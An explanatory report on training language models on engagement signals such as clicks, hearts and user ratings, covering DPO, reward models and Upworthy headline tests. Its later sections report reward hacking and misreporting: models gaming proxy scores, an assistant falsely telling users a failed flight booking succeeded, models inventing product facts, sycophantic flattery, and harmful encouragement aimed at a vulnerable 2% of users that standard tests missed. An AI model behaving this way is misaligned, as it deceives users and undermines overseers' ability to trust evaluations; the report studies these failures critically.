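# Training generative models on engagement: how clickbait, exaggeration and a shrinking vocabulary arise

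## How is a language model trained on clicks?

Large language models, which power chat assistants such as ChatGPT, produce text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or piece of a word. Publishers, shops and advertisers now use them to write headlines, email subject lines and advertisements. A general-purpose model can write a headline, but it may not attract more clicks than an editor's. Many firms have years of records showing which wording won more clicks, and they use these to train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. Sudhir (2026) presents this as the standard solution in *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, a talk to marketing researchers. But the records don't show why the winning wording won, and a model trained on them can drift towards sensational words, exaggeration and a small stock of phrases.

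### The experiment behind the data

An A/B test shows different versions of a text to randomly chosen readers and compares the results. Each showing is one impression. The click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions, so a headline with 3,000 impressions and 45 clicks has a rate of 1.5%.

Randomly choosing which readers see each headline makes the comparison fair. If an editor runs one headline on Monday and another on Tuesday, the difference in clicks may come from the day's news or from who happened to be online. With random assignment, such influences affect all versions alike. A firm without experiments can still fine-tune on its ordinary click logs, but Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, warns that time trends may then affect both what the firm wrote and how readers responded.

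The main public collection of A/B tests on headlines comes from Upworthy, a US media publisher founded in 2012 that became famous and then notorious for its headlines. *When curiosity gaps backfire*, a study of such headlines, describes an early success in which the founders changed a video's caption from "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" to "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This ...", and the video drew 17 million views.

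Upworthy tested every article before promoting it. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) contains the results of 32,487 of these tests, run from January 2013 to April 2015. For each article, writers and editors made several "packages", each a headline with an image and sometimes a short description. The website randomly assigned each browser session to one package. Editors watched the counts on a dashboard, stopped the test when they felt they had seen enough, and usually published the best performer. The archive holds 150,817 packages, with 538 million impressions and 8.2 million clicks, an overall click-through rate of 1.5%. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) gives averages of only 3,569 impressions and 54 clicks per package.

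This archive needs cleaning before anyone trains a model on it. Packages in the same test often differ in image as well as headline, so a fair comparison of wording can only use packages that share an image. In *Author Correction*, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) reported that a caching problem had probably broken the random assignment between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014. The problem may have affected 7,004 tests, 22% of the total, and they advise researchers to exclude that period from any causal analysis.

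### From a test to a preference pair

Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, print one real comparison from the archive. Two headlines led to the same article about Batman and mental illness:

- "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree." Click-through rate: 1.20%.
- "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" Click-through rate: 0.27%.

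The winner drew more than four times as many clicks per impression. This gap is not typical, because Jung and An kept only pairs whose difference was statistically significant, then used a fixed rule to find a short example that untrained models guess wrong. The median click-through rate in their training data is about 1.0%.

To turn this test into a training example, an engineer stores the article (or a summary of it) with the two headlines and marks the winner. This is called a preference pair, and it is usually written with *x* for the article, *y_w* for the winning headline and *y_l* for the losing one.

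This step discards much of the information from the test, because the pair records only which headline had the higher click rate. Sudhir's talk shows another Upworthy comparison, on the death penalty, in which the headlines scored 0.87% and 0.63%. They received 26 and 19 clicks, on about 3,000 impressions each. Two equally good headlines would differ by at least that much by chance in roughly a quarter of such tests. Yet in its basic form, the training gives this pair the same weight as the Batman pair.

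The data also doesn't show why the headline won. The winning Batman headline leaves out the hero's name, is written in the first person, doesn't use the word "crazy" and contains no question. Any of these features, or something else, might explain the clicks. Outcome-only fine-tuning trains a model on which text won, without information about why. It comes in several forms.

### Imitating the winners

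The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, or training by example. The engineer discards the losing headlines and trains the model to reproduce the winning ones. The software gives the model an article and steps through the winning headline one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability that the model assigns to the headline's next token. After thousands of headlines, the model writes headlines similar to the winning ones.

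Imitating winning headlines cannot teach a model which features made them win. Both Batman headlines concern a superhero's mental health and have the chatty Upworthy tone, and a model that sees only the winner learns these shared features as readily as the ones that earned the extra clicks. Imitation is still useful as a first stage. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) recommends it for building a starting model when none trained on similar text exists.

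Some imitation models learn from examples chosen without regard to clicks. One is the model behind an ad-writing tool that Meta, the owner of Facebook, launched in November 2023. It was trained on curated rewrites of advertisements, written by a larger language model and later also by human contractors, who followed instructions such as "make actionable".

### A reward model and reinforcement learning

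Meta's next model did learn from clicks. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta built it in two steps.

They began by training a reward model, a second model that writes nothing and only gives a text a score, *r*(*x*, *y*). The scores have to fit the observed wins. The link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical formula for contests:

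$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If two texts have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A text that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the actual winners as probable as possible.

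The data came from advertisers who had tried several human-written texts with the same image and target audience. Jiang and colleagues built about 7 million pairs from texts with at least 2,000 impressions each. On pairs outside its training data, the reward model picked the better text about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Its accuracy was probably low partly because the two texts in many pairs must have performed almost equally well.

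Then came reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. The language model writes an advertisement, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring text more likely next time. The quantity to maximise is

$$\text{average of } r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, a copy of the same model from before training on clicks. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. The number β (beta) sets how strongly training penalizes this difference. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for text like its training data, and without a penalty the language model may collapse to a single high-scoring answer. Jiang and colleagues added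 a penalty on length because their model tended to write ever longer advertisements.

In a ten-week A/B test with 34,849 advertisers, the new model, AdLlama, raised the click-through rate by 6.7% over the imitation model, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. But when the engineers trained the model past a certain number of steps, its advertisements became irrelevant or repetitive, even though the reward model's score kept rising. They therefore used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small round of human judgements to decide which saved version to keep.

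### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the writing model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues arrived at it by solving the reinforcement learning problem above with algebra. In the solution, a text's reward equals β times the logarithm of how much more probable the trained model makes it than the reference model does, plus a term that depends only on the article. Both headlines in a pair belong to the same article, so that extra term cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is β times the difference between two shifts, where the shift of a headline is the logarithm just described:

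$$s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)$$

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. The symbols are:

- *x*: the article, or whatever else the model receives as its prompt.
- *y_w* and *y_l*: the winning and the losing headline.
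- π_θ(*y* | *x*): the probability that the model in training gives to headline *y* for article *x*. The letter θ stands for its weights, which training changes.
- π_ref(*y* | *x*): the same probability under the reference model, which stays fixed.
- log: the natural logarithm.
- *s*(*y*): the shift, which is positive if training has made a headline more likely, and negative if it has made it less likely.
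- σ: the same function as in the reward model.
- β: a positive number that the engineer chooses.

Before training, the two models are identical, both shifts are zero, and the loss on the Batman pair is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the "superhero" headline and halves that of the "What gives?" headline. The bracket equals log 4, about 1.39. With β at 1, the loss falls to 0.22. With β at 0.1, it falls only to 0.63, and training keeps pushing in the same direction almost as strongly as at the start.

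Beta controls how strongly DPO holds the model to the reference model, and lowering it allows much more drift. The table gives the factor by which the winner's probability must grow relative to the loser's before the loss on one pair falls to 0.22.

| Beta | Growth needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 16 times |
| 0.1 | about 1 million times |

These figures treat the pair in isolation, whereas a real model has to fit thousands of pairs with one set of weights. *From What Works to Why It Works*, a study of fine-tuning on headline tests, notes that beta limits how far the model drifts but not in which direction.

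Each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The step is larger when the model still ranks the loser above the winner. Because DPO trains on existing texts, the model does not have to generate any during training, so DPO is simpler than reinforcement learning and takes less compute.

Training on clicks does not guarantee success. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, tried plain DPO on product titles for an Alibaba shopping platform. They tested machine-written titles against the human-written title of the same item, and made a preference pair from the two whenever the machine-written title won. After training on 50,000 pairs, the model's titles won only 42.1% of live comparisons with human-written ones.

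Chen and colleagues blame a lack of data, because few items had gathered many page views after two weeks of testing. To check this, they trained separate models on items with different numbers of page views. The model trained on items with at most 100 page views ranked 52.3% of reliable test pairs correctly, and the one trained on items with more than 500 ranked 57.6% correctly. Their full method, which gives more weight to large and repeatable wins and starts from more varied candidate titles, did better. On the live platform, it raised the click-through rate by 1.11% in relative terms over the human-written titles.

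### Picking a winner and writing one

Much of the research on headline tests uses models to choose between headlines rather than write them. Jung and An fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights to predict which of two headlines had won. It was right on 86.5% of 2,892 pairs from after the period its training data covered, compared with 53.7% before fine-tuning. (Meta's 57% is not comparable, because Jung and An tested only pairs with a clear winner.) *LOLA* combines such predictions with live testing to choose among headlines that people have written.

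A system that only selects headlines can at worst pick the most lurid one that an editor was willing to propose. A model that writes headlines can produce wording that nobody tested and nobody at the publisher thought of, and it can do so for every article on the site.

Reinforcement learning combines the two kinds of model by having a predictor score new texts from a generator. Scoring these texts is harder than ranking two headlines by professional editors, because the generator may produce phrasing unlike anything in the click data. Jung and An suggest that a model like theirs could do the scoring, but they have not tried it. Their 86.5% is therefore good evidence that clicks contain a learnable signal, but it doesn't show what headlines a model would write if it were trained on that signal.

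### Names for what goes wrong

A proxy is the measured quantity that training maximises in place of the real goal. Jiang and colleagues say they use clicks as a proxy for purchases, because advertisers want purchases but these are so rare that the data on them is very noisy. A newspaper might want readers who finish the article and come back tomorrow, but it too will usually have click data available.

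Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy in a way that does not serve the real goal. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trace it to the gap between proxy and goal, and explain that under strong optimisation a model shifts towards outputs that score high while the thing people wanted gets worse. The repetitive advertisements at Meta, whose scores kept climbing, are a clear example. Headlines are harder to judge, because readers do choose to click on lurid ones.

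An invented news item can show how the other terms differ. In it, a town library will stay open two hours longer on Sundays. A sober headline would be "Town library extends Sunday hours".

Clickbait is wording that wins clicks by withholding or overstating what the article contains. For example, the headline "The library just changed one thing about Sundays, and parents can't stop talking about it" doesn't say what changed, and the article doesn't mention any parents talking about it. Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, treat clickbait as the far end of a scale, where a writer takes legitimate ways of attracting attention much too far. People also use the word more loosely. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024) distinguishes clickbait as a style from text optimised for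 clicks, and notes that a *New York Times* headline can be very effective without the style.

Hyperbole is wording stronger than the facts warrant, as in the headline "Library's breathtaking Sunday revolution will transform family life". The headline tells the reader that the story is about the library and Sundays, but it claims too much, and would do so even if nobody clicked. Hyperbole and clickbait overlap when a headline overstates its article to win clicks.

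Vocabulary collapse is a fall in the variety of words a model uses, with a few words overused and rare ones lost. It shows up as repetition across headlines, such as when a model offers "the shocking truth" about Sundays at the library, the new bus timetable and school lunches, so detecting it requires counting words across many outputs. *From What Works to Why It Works* did this and found that standard fine-tuning had raised the share of generated headlines with the word "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%.

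## What happens to a model's writing when it is trained on engagement?

Engagement is any sign that people responded to a text, such as a click, a comment or a good rating. Researchers have trained models on all of these and compared the writing before and after. The changes range from one overused word to invented facts about a product.

### A few words take over

*From What Works to Why It Works* reports that "shocking" appeared about 7 times per 1,000 headlines before fine-tuning and about 437 times afterwards, a 62-fold increase. Sudhir says in his talk that plain DPO on the Upworthy tests made stock clickbait phrases 10 to 25 times as common. That multiple doesn't show how common the phrases became, since a phrase that starts in one headline out of 1,000 and becomes 25 times as common still appears in only 25.

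The model's vocabulary also shrank. Sudhir's slides show that the trained model overused its top five words, while rare words (apparently those ranked below 500th in frequency) vanished. *From What Works to Why It Works*, the Yale working paper behind the talk, treats stronger hyperbole and a narrower vocabulary as separate effects, though its abstract gives no figures for either.

Sudhir gives the untrained model very low scores for catchiness, 12% to 25%, and the training was meant to produce livelier headlines. But using the same adjective on almost half the stories doesn't suit a website that covers both executions and superheroes.

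These results come from one dataset, 23,437 tested headlines from Upworthy, so it is hard to know how far they apply to other publishers. A model trained on a bank's email subject lines might learn quite different habits. Neither the abstract nor the slides give the value of beta, so readers can't tell whether keeping the trained model closer to the reference model would have kept "shocking" rare. The researchers also use standard fine-tuning as the baseline for their proposed remedy, and researchers often put less effort into tuning a baseline than into tuning their own method.

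A chat assistant at Meta developed a similar verbal habit, with a different word. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained it on users' reactions. Meta AI users can press on a reply to give it a heart, called a "Love reaction", but only about one reply in 1,000 gets one. They trained a reward model on a million replies to predict the hearts. They then trained a Llama model with 70 billion weights by reinforcement learning, combining the heart score with scores for helpfulness and safety.

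A live A/B test compared three versions of the model that differed only in the weight on the heart score, with at least a million prompts for each. The helpfulness column comes from a separate test, in which a reward model trained on expert judgements scored the replies.

| Weight on hearts | Love reactions | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% | baseline |
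| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

In the old data, replies with "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive a heart, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. The trained model began to end conversations itself. When one user typed gibberish several times, the most strongly trained version answered each message with a farewell. When another user greeted the assistant, it replied that it had been nice chatting. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

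A fourfold rise to 2.8% is mild next to what happened to "shocking". Perhaps the helpfulness and safety scores, which carried most of the weight, held the model back, but the two projects differ in so much else that the comparison can't settle it. In one respect the Meta evidence is better. Since the three versions had the same training apart from the weight on hearts, and "bye" became more common at each step, the experiment ties the tic to the engagement signal itself. (The 28% gain is also smaller than it sounds, at about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies.)

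### Louder text, and sometimes nonsense

Researchers were training headline-writing models on popularity well before ChatGPT. In *Clickbait?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) set out to generate sensational headlines in Chinese, and based their measure of success on readers' comments rather than clicks. They collected about 170,000 heavily commented headlines from Tencent News, a large Chinese news site, and trained a scorer to distinguish them from headlines written by a summarising program.

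This is a rough measure of sensationalism. A scorer trained this way can do well partly by recognising machine-written text, and an article may attract comments because of its subject. On 100 headlines that people had labelled as sensational or not, the scorer agreed with the majority 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Xu and colleagues used the score as the reward for reinforcement learning, and some of the resulting headlines were nonsense. One began sensibly, with ten design principles for wearable devices, then continued, in their translation, "this message message pity introduction". The headline scored 0.99996 out of 1.

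To prevent this, the researchers mixed reinforcement learning with imitation of human headlines. The model mostly imitated human headlines that were already sensational, and the reward counted for more when the human headline was dull. The researchers also dropped the dullest headlines from the training data. Ten people then judged headlines for each of 50 articles.

| Writer | Judged sensational | Judged fluent |
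|---|---|---|
| Summarising model | 42.6% | 80.0% |
| Same model, after reinforcement learning with a fixed mix | 51.8% | 79.4% |
| Same model, after reinforcement learning with the adjusted mix | 60.8% | 79.4% |
| Human authors | 57.8% | 80.6% |

The best version's headlines were slightly more sensational than those written by humans, though the gap was too small to rule out chance. Readers found them about as fluent as the untrained model's headlines, so the gibberish was avoidable. The project aimed for a more sensational tone, so that change counts as a success, while the gibberish was a side effect, much like the repetitive advertisements at Meta.

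Some of the new headlines only added emotion, such as the comment "this is crazy" on a report of rising house prices in the city of Baoding. Others changed the meaning. Where the summarising model had written of a "trap" in India's economic recovery, the trained model generated a question about whether India would become the next China, which suggests nearly the opposite. Xu and colleagues found that the number of words the generated headlines shared with the human ones hardly changed, but counting shared words can't detect a change in meaning like this.

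Han and colleagues found that training Meta's assistant to get more hearts from users made its replies more cheerful and increased their use of exclamation marks, although their average length changed by no more than 2%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where users had given the most hearts before. Engagement training seems to push a model towards whatever tone readers reward, such as alarm or warmth. In *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025), it pushed news articles towards more polarising text.

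### False claims

A false claim about a product is a more serious fault than an overused word because it may be illegal. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether models that compete for an audience start to make false claims. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign messages for US congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

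OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated all 20 readers used in the training, with a different character description for each. For each product, candidate or article, the model being trained wrote two versions, and each reader commented on both and chose one. El and Zou then fine-tuned that model on the version most readers chose. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

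In a sales pitch for a sports watch case, the untrained model didn't mention the material. After training on winning versions, the model described the case as made of "high-quality materials", and after text feedback, as made of soft, flexible silicone. The product description doesn't mention silicone. In a post about a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta, the model changed "at least 78" deaths to 80 after text feedback.

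El and Zou had GPT-4o compare each text with its source and flag harmful content. The table gives the share of texts flagged before and after text-feedback training.

| What GPT-4o flagged | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Campaign messages with disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Campaign messages with populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
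| Posts with disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Posts that encourage unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. On social media posts, Qwen's disinformation rate nearly tripled from a low start while Llama's fell by more than a quarter, so the two ended fairly close together. El and Zou count populist rhetoric as a harm because it oversimplifies issues and sets groups against each other, though whether it belongs on the list is open to argument.

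Most of the rates are low, so percentage changes in them can easily mislead. The misrepresentation rate for Qwen's sales pitches rose by 40%, but that is about four more flagged pitches out of 1,024. El and Zou's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was, because it pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from a different training run. In the run with the 6.3-point gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, and in the run with the 14.0% rise, the gain was 5.9 points. The abstract's election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation and populism. "Sales" and "votes" are simulated readers' choices between two texts. Across all runs, the trained models won between 50.1% and 57.5% of comparisons with their untrained versions.

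El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers defined by facts such as age and income instead of by character descriptions. The trained models again won more often. Misrepresentation and populism rose again in all four combinations of model and training method, though some of the increases in misrepresentation were smaller than the variation between repeated checks. The results for the other harms were less consistent with the first experiment. Disinformation in campaign messages did not change on average, encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly, and disinformation in posts fell in three of the four combinations.

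Real people took part only at the end, when they judged the sales pitches. They compared pitches Llama wrote before and after text-feedback training, and in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%) they said the trained model's pitch would make them more likely to buy. This is close to the 55.9% from simulated readers, which makes the simulation more believable as a guide to people's preferences. The result doesn't show how often a pitch won because of a false claim, or whether anyone would still have preferred it after learning the claim was false.

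Training on the readers' comments led, on average, to side effects about as large as training on the winners alone, even though the comments explain what people liked. The readers couldn't check the product, so a made-up silicone case could please them as much as a real one.

### Flattery and deception in chat assistants

A chat assistant writes for one reader at a time, and that reader may also rate the reply. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what could go wrong when a model is trained on its users' ratings. They started with a safety-trained Llama model with 8 billion weights. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers retrained it on those ratings over several rounds. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method related to DPO that learns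 from single replies marked good or bad instead of from pairs.

In one scenario, a user asked the assistant to book a flight and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the tool and tended to rate the assistant badly if it admitted the error. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another, people told a therapy chatbot about an urge to use drugs, steal or become violent, and rewarded it for supporting them. The trained model did so and sometimes offered practical tips. On political questions, the model had already leaned towards the user's opinion, and after training it endorsed even extreme views. Most of these changes appeared within a few rounds.

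Williams and colleagues designed simulated users who reward bad behaviour, so their results partly reflect that design. They describe one scenario, in which people feel better after taking harmful advice, as unrealistic. For a later experiment, whose result is harder to dismiss, they changed the therapy scenario so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from their background descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

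A developer could easily miss this, because scores on standard tests for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of honesty) and toxic language often barely changed. With 2% of users affected, they didn't change at all. When the researchers filtered out training conversations that another model judged harmful, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but more often steered people away from booking. The results held for other models with up to 27 billion weights. However, every rating came from a language model, and Williams and colleagues measured harmful conduct but didn't count words or phrases.

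OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

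The same update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data, and OpenAI thinks each of these changes, like the ratings, may have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish counts of sycophantic replies before and after the update, so the effect can't be compared with the figures for "shocking" or "bye". The case is still valuable because it happened in a product that 500 million people used each week.

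The OpenAI update also shows how engagement data can mislead a company both in training and in the decision to release. OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went by the users' response. According to a *New York Times* report retold by The Decoder, a technology news site, a version called "HH" internally won the A/B tests because people returned to it more often, although the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic.

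### Which effects recur?

These projects differ in who supplied the engagement and in what the researchers looked for.

| Source | Who responded to the text | Effect examined |
|---|---|---|
| *From What Works to Why It Works*; Sudhir | Real readers, by clicking | Overused words, clickbait phrases, hyperbole, lost vocabulary |
| Xu and colleagues | Real readers, by commenting | Sensational tone, fluency |
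| Han and colleagues | Real users, by giving hearts | Overused "bye", cheerful tone, lower helpfulness |
| El and Zou | Simulated readers, by choosing | False claims, populism, unsafe encouragement |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users, by rating | Deception, harmful encouragement, extreme agreement |
| OpenAI | Real users, by rating | Sycophancy, described without a rate |

Among the effects seen with real people's responses, a stronger tone recurs most clearly. It appears in Upworthy's headlines, the Chinese headlines and Meta's chat replies, though whether the text becomes alarming or cheerful depends on readers' tastes. Models have overused a rewarded word in both headlines and chat. Reinforcement learning has also produced high-scoring but poor text in the Chinese headlines and Meta's advertisements. Excessive agreement appeared first in simulation and then in a public product.

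The evidence that training on engagement produces false claims is weaker. El and Zou found such claims, as did Williams and colleagues, but both studies used simulated audiences, and El and Zou's results for disinformation changed with how those audiences were described. Their results for misrepresentation in sales pitches and populism in campaign messages varied less. It would be useful to know how many headlines from a model trained on real clicks contradict their articles, which can't be learned by counting uses of "shocking".

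Other effects have each been reported by only one project. Only the Yale researchers have found that rare words disappear after training on clicks, or that one word appears in as many as 43.7% of a model's texts. Williams and colleagues are the only ones to report a model treating a vulnerable 2% of users differently. This effect would be the hardest to notice in a live product, because the other 98% of users would not experience it.

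## What do click tests teach a model, and what do they leave out?

After training on Upworthy's headline tests, the Yale model used "shocking" 62 times as often as before. This increase may not mean that the word itself drew more clicks in those tests. There seems to be no published estimate of how "shocking", or any other single sensational word, affects clicks. The estimated effects of broader features of wording, such as numbers or emotional language, are mostly small.

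### Which wording wins clicks?

In *The Language That Drives Engagement*, Banerjee and Urminsky (2025) used thousands of Upworthy's tests to check what psychologists and the media industry believe about persuasive writing. Wording affected clicks, but those beliefs did not reliably predict which wording would help or hurt. Their early draft (2021) gives detailed results for 3,346 tests, but they marked it as preliminary, so the final figures may differ.

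The researchers used software to count different kinds of words in each headline and combined the counts into 36 features. Then they checked whether headlines with more of a feature drew more clicks than others in the same test. Thirteen features had a clear effect after a strict correction for testing so many at once. Clicks rose when headlines included numbers, concrete wording, emotional intensity, stories about individual people, or forward reference (pointing to something the headline doesn't identify, as in "This is what happened when he said sorry!"). Clicks fell with positive emotion, questions, and the words "we" and "you". For most features, an increase of one standard deviation changed the click-through rate by no more than about 3%, for example from 1.60% to 1.65%.

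"Shocking" could plausibly count towards either of two features among the 36. One is emotional intensity, which raised clicks. The other combined surprise words with internet abbreviations and unusual punctuation, and had no clear effect.

Another large analysis of the archive, *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), found that each negative word in an average-length headline (about 15 words) raised the click-through rate by 2.3%. According to Upworthy's account of the study, a positive word lowered it by 1.0%, and readers preferred headlines expressing sadness to those expressing joy, fear or anger. If "shocking" works like an average negative word, it would raise a click-through rate of 1.50% to about 1.53%. An advantage that small doesn't by itself explain why the word ended up in 43.7% of the model's headlines.

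Headlines with numbers seem to do a little better. Jung and An cite a 2026 analysis of the archive by Ellen Peters and colleagues, in which numerals raised the click-through rate by 5.2% after controls. In Jung and An's own comparison of seven features, headlines won more often if they contained digits, ran longer or used words like "I" and "my". Question marks had the strongest link with the results. On their figures, when only one headline in a pair had a question mark, it beat the other headline only about a third of the time.

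The results of these studies sometimes conflict, even though the studies share an archive. *Reading dies in complexity* reports that readers at both Upworthy and the *Washington Post* preferred simple headlines to complex ones, whereas Banerjee and Urminsky found, in a draft, that headlines that were longer and harder to read got more clicks. They also found no effect of the word "I". The researchers used different measures and controls, so both sets of results could be correct. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to treat any of these averages as a rule for writing headlines.

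### How well can a model learn the signal?

Each feature has a small effect, but a model can combine many of them. Jung and An tested how much this helps by keeping the model the same and changing only what it learned from. When they simply asked Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, which of two headlines it would click, it did little better than chance. It did far better after training on click records from earlier tests.

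| Predictor | Winners picked |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, only asked | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger commercial model, only asked | 72.1% |
| Simple statistical classifier, trained on test results | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on each headline's share of the clicks | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the counts of impressions and clicks | 87.4% |

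The difference between the last two rows is small enough to be chance. The larger gaps show that access to the click data mattered more than model size. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a commercial model, improved from 62.8% to 71.2% accuracy when given ten similar pairs with their results, but it was still far less accurate than the small trained model.

One thing the model learned from training was to avoid headlines with question marks. When Jung and An asked the untrained model which headline it would click, it tended to pick those headlines, although readers avoided them. After training, it avoided them about as strongly as readers did.

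The Upworthy archive is public, so the model might have already seen the headlines and memorized the published winners. Jung and An checked by giving the untrained model the first half of 600 headlines. It completed only one exactly and did no better on winners than on losers. Memorization therefore probably doesn't explain the result, although a model could retain some trace of a headline without being able to reproduce it.

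The 86.5% applies to fairly easy comparisons, because Jung and An kept only pairs with a clear winner, and a third of the later tests had no such pair. Picking the best of all the headlines in a test, about four on average, is harder. The best model's first choice had the highest click-through rate in 47.0% of tests, compared with 25.1% for guessing. Some of the misses must be due to the tests, because the headline with the highest measured rate isn't always the one readers like best.

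Jung and An also trained models on other kinds of behaviour, with mixed results. On short videos, a model trained on likes used the title and category to predict whether a video was among the most or least liked per view. It was right 71.8% of the time, against 60.6% for Sonnet without training. A formula that used only title length scored 68.6%, so the model may have relied largely on length, although it still learned something when Jung and An trained and tested it on videos matched for length. On Microsoft's news site, knowing which articles a person had clicked before helped a great deal. With that history, Sonnet predicted the next click as well as the trained model did.

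Watch time was the hardest to predict. For the Chinese app Kuaishou, the researchers took pairs of videos that the same person had seen on the same day, one of which the person had watched for at least 18 seconds or to the end. A model trained on 20,000 such pairs picked the right video from the captions 56.2% of the time. This shows that training on records of behaviour doesn't always produce a good predictor. It doesn't prove that headlines can't predict how long people read, because a video's caption may have little to do with how watchable the video is. The 86.5% result shows that the model has learned what Upworthy's readers clicked on from 2013 to 2015, but it doesn't measure whether those clicks reflect what readers value.

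### Random assignment doesn't isolate a word

Random assignment makes the comparison between two headlines fair, and *Linguistic effects on news headline success* points out that the article and the rest of the homepage also stay the same. If enough people see each version, the difference in clicks must come from the headlines.

But it comes from the whole headline. In the death penalty test from the Yale slides, the losing version was "$3 Million Is What It Takes For A State To Legally Kill Someone". The winner mentioned the execution of innocent people and ended with "But This?" It was four words longer, contained no number, asked a question and hinted at something it didn't name. One could write the difference in appeal as a sum:

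$$\Delta = a\,(\text{length}) + b\,(\text{number}) + c\,(\text{question}) + d\,(\text{hint}) + \dots$$

Each bracket is the difference between the two headlines on one feature, and each letter is how much that feature matters. The test gives only the value of Δ, which isn't enough to determine four or more unknown letters. Going by the averages above, the extra length and the hint should have helped the winner, while the question mark and the missing number should have hurt it. But perhaps none of the four mattered, and readers cared more about innocent people than about money.

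With thousands of tests, a statistical model can separate the effect of including a number in a headline from the effect of the headline's length, provided numbers appear in both long and short headlines. It can't do this for features that nearly always occur together, or for features that nobody thought to measure. *Causal text* makes the same point about the Upworthy data: headlines usually differ by more than one word, so it's hard to attribute an effect to any particular word. Upworthy's editors had no reason to change one word at a time, because they wanted the best headline for that day's article. Laboratory studies can change a single word and keep the rest fixed, but they cover few words and their results may not apply elsewhere.

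DPO doesn't separate the features either. A headline's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so training towards the winner affects all its words at once. If the winner contains "shocking", a number and a hint, the model can only learn which of them attracted the clicks from other pairs in which they occur separately.

A second gap is that Upworthy randomized which headline each reader saw, but not which words were used for each article. Editors chose the words, and presumably wrote "shocking" mostly about stories that had something shocking in them. If so, the tests show how the word performs on such stories, but reveal little about how it would perform on a story about a library's new opening hours.

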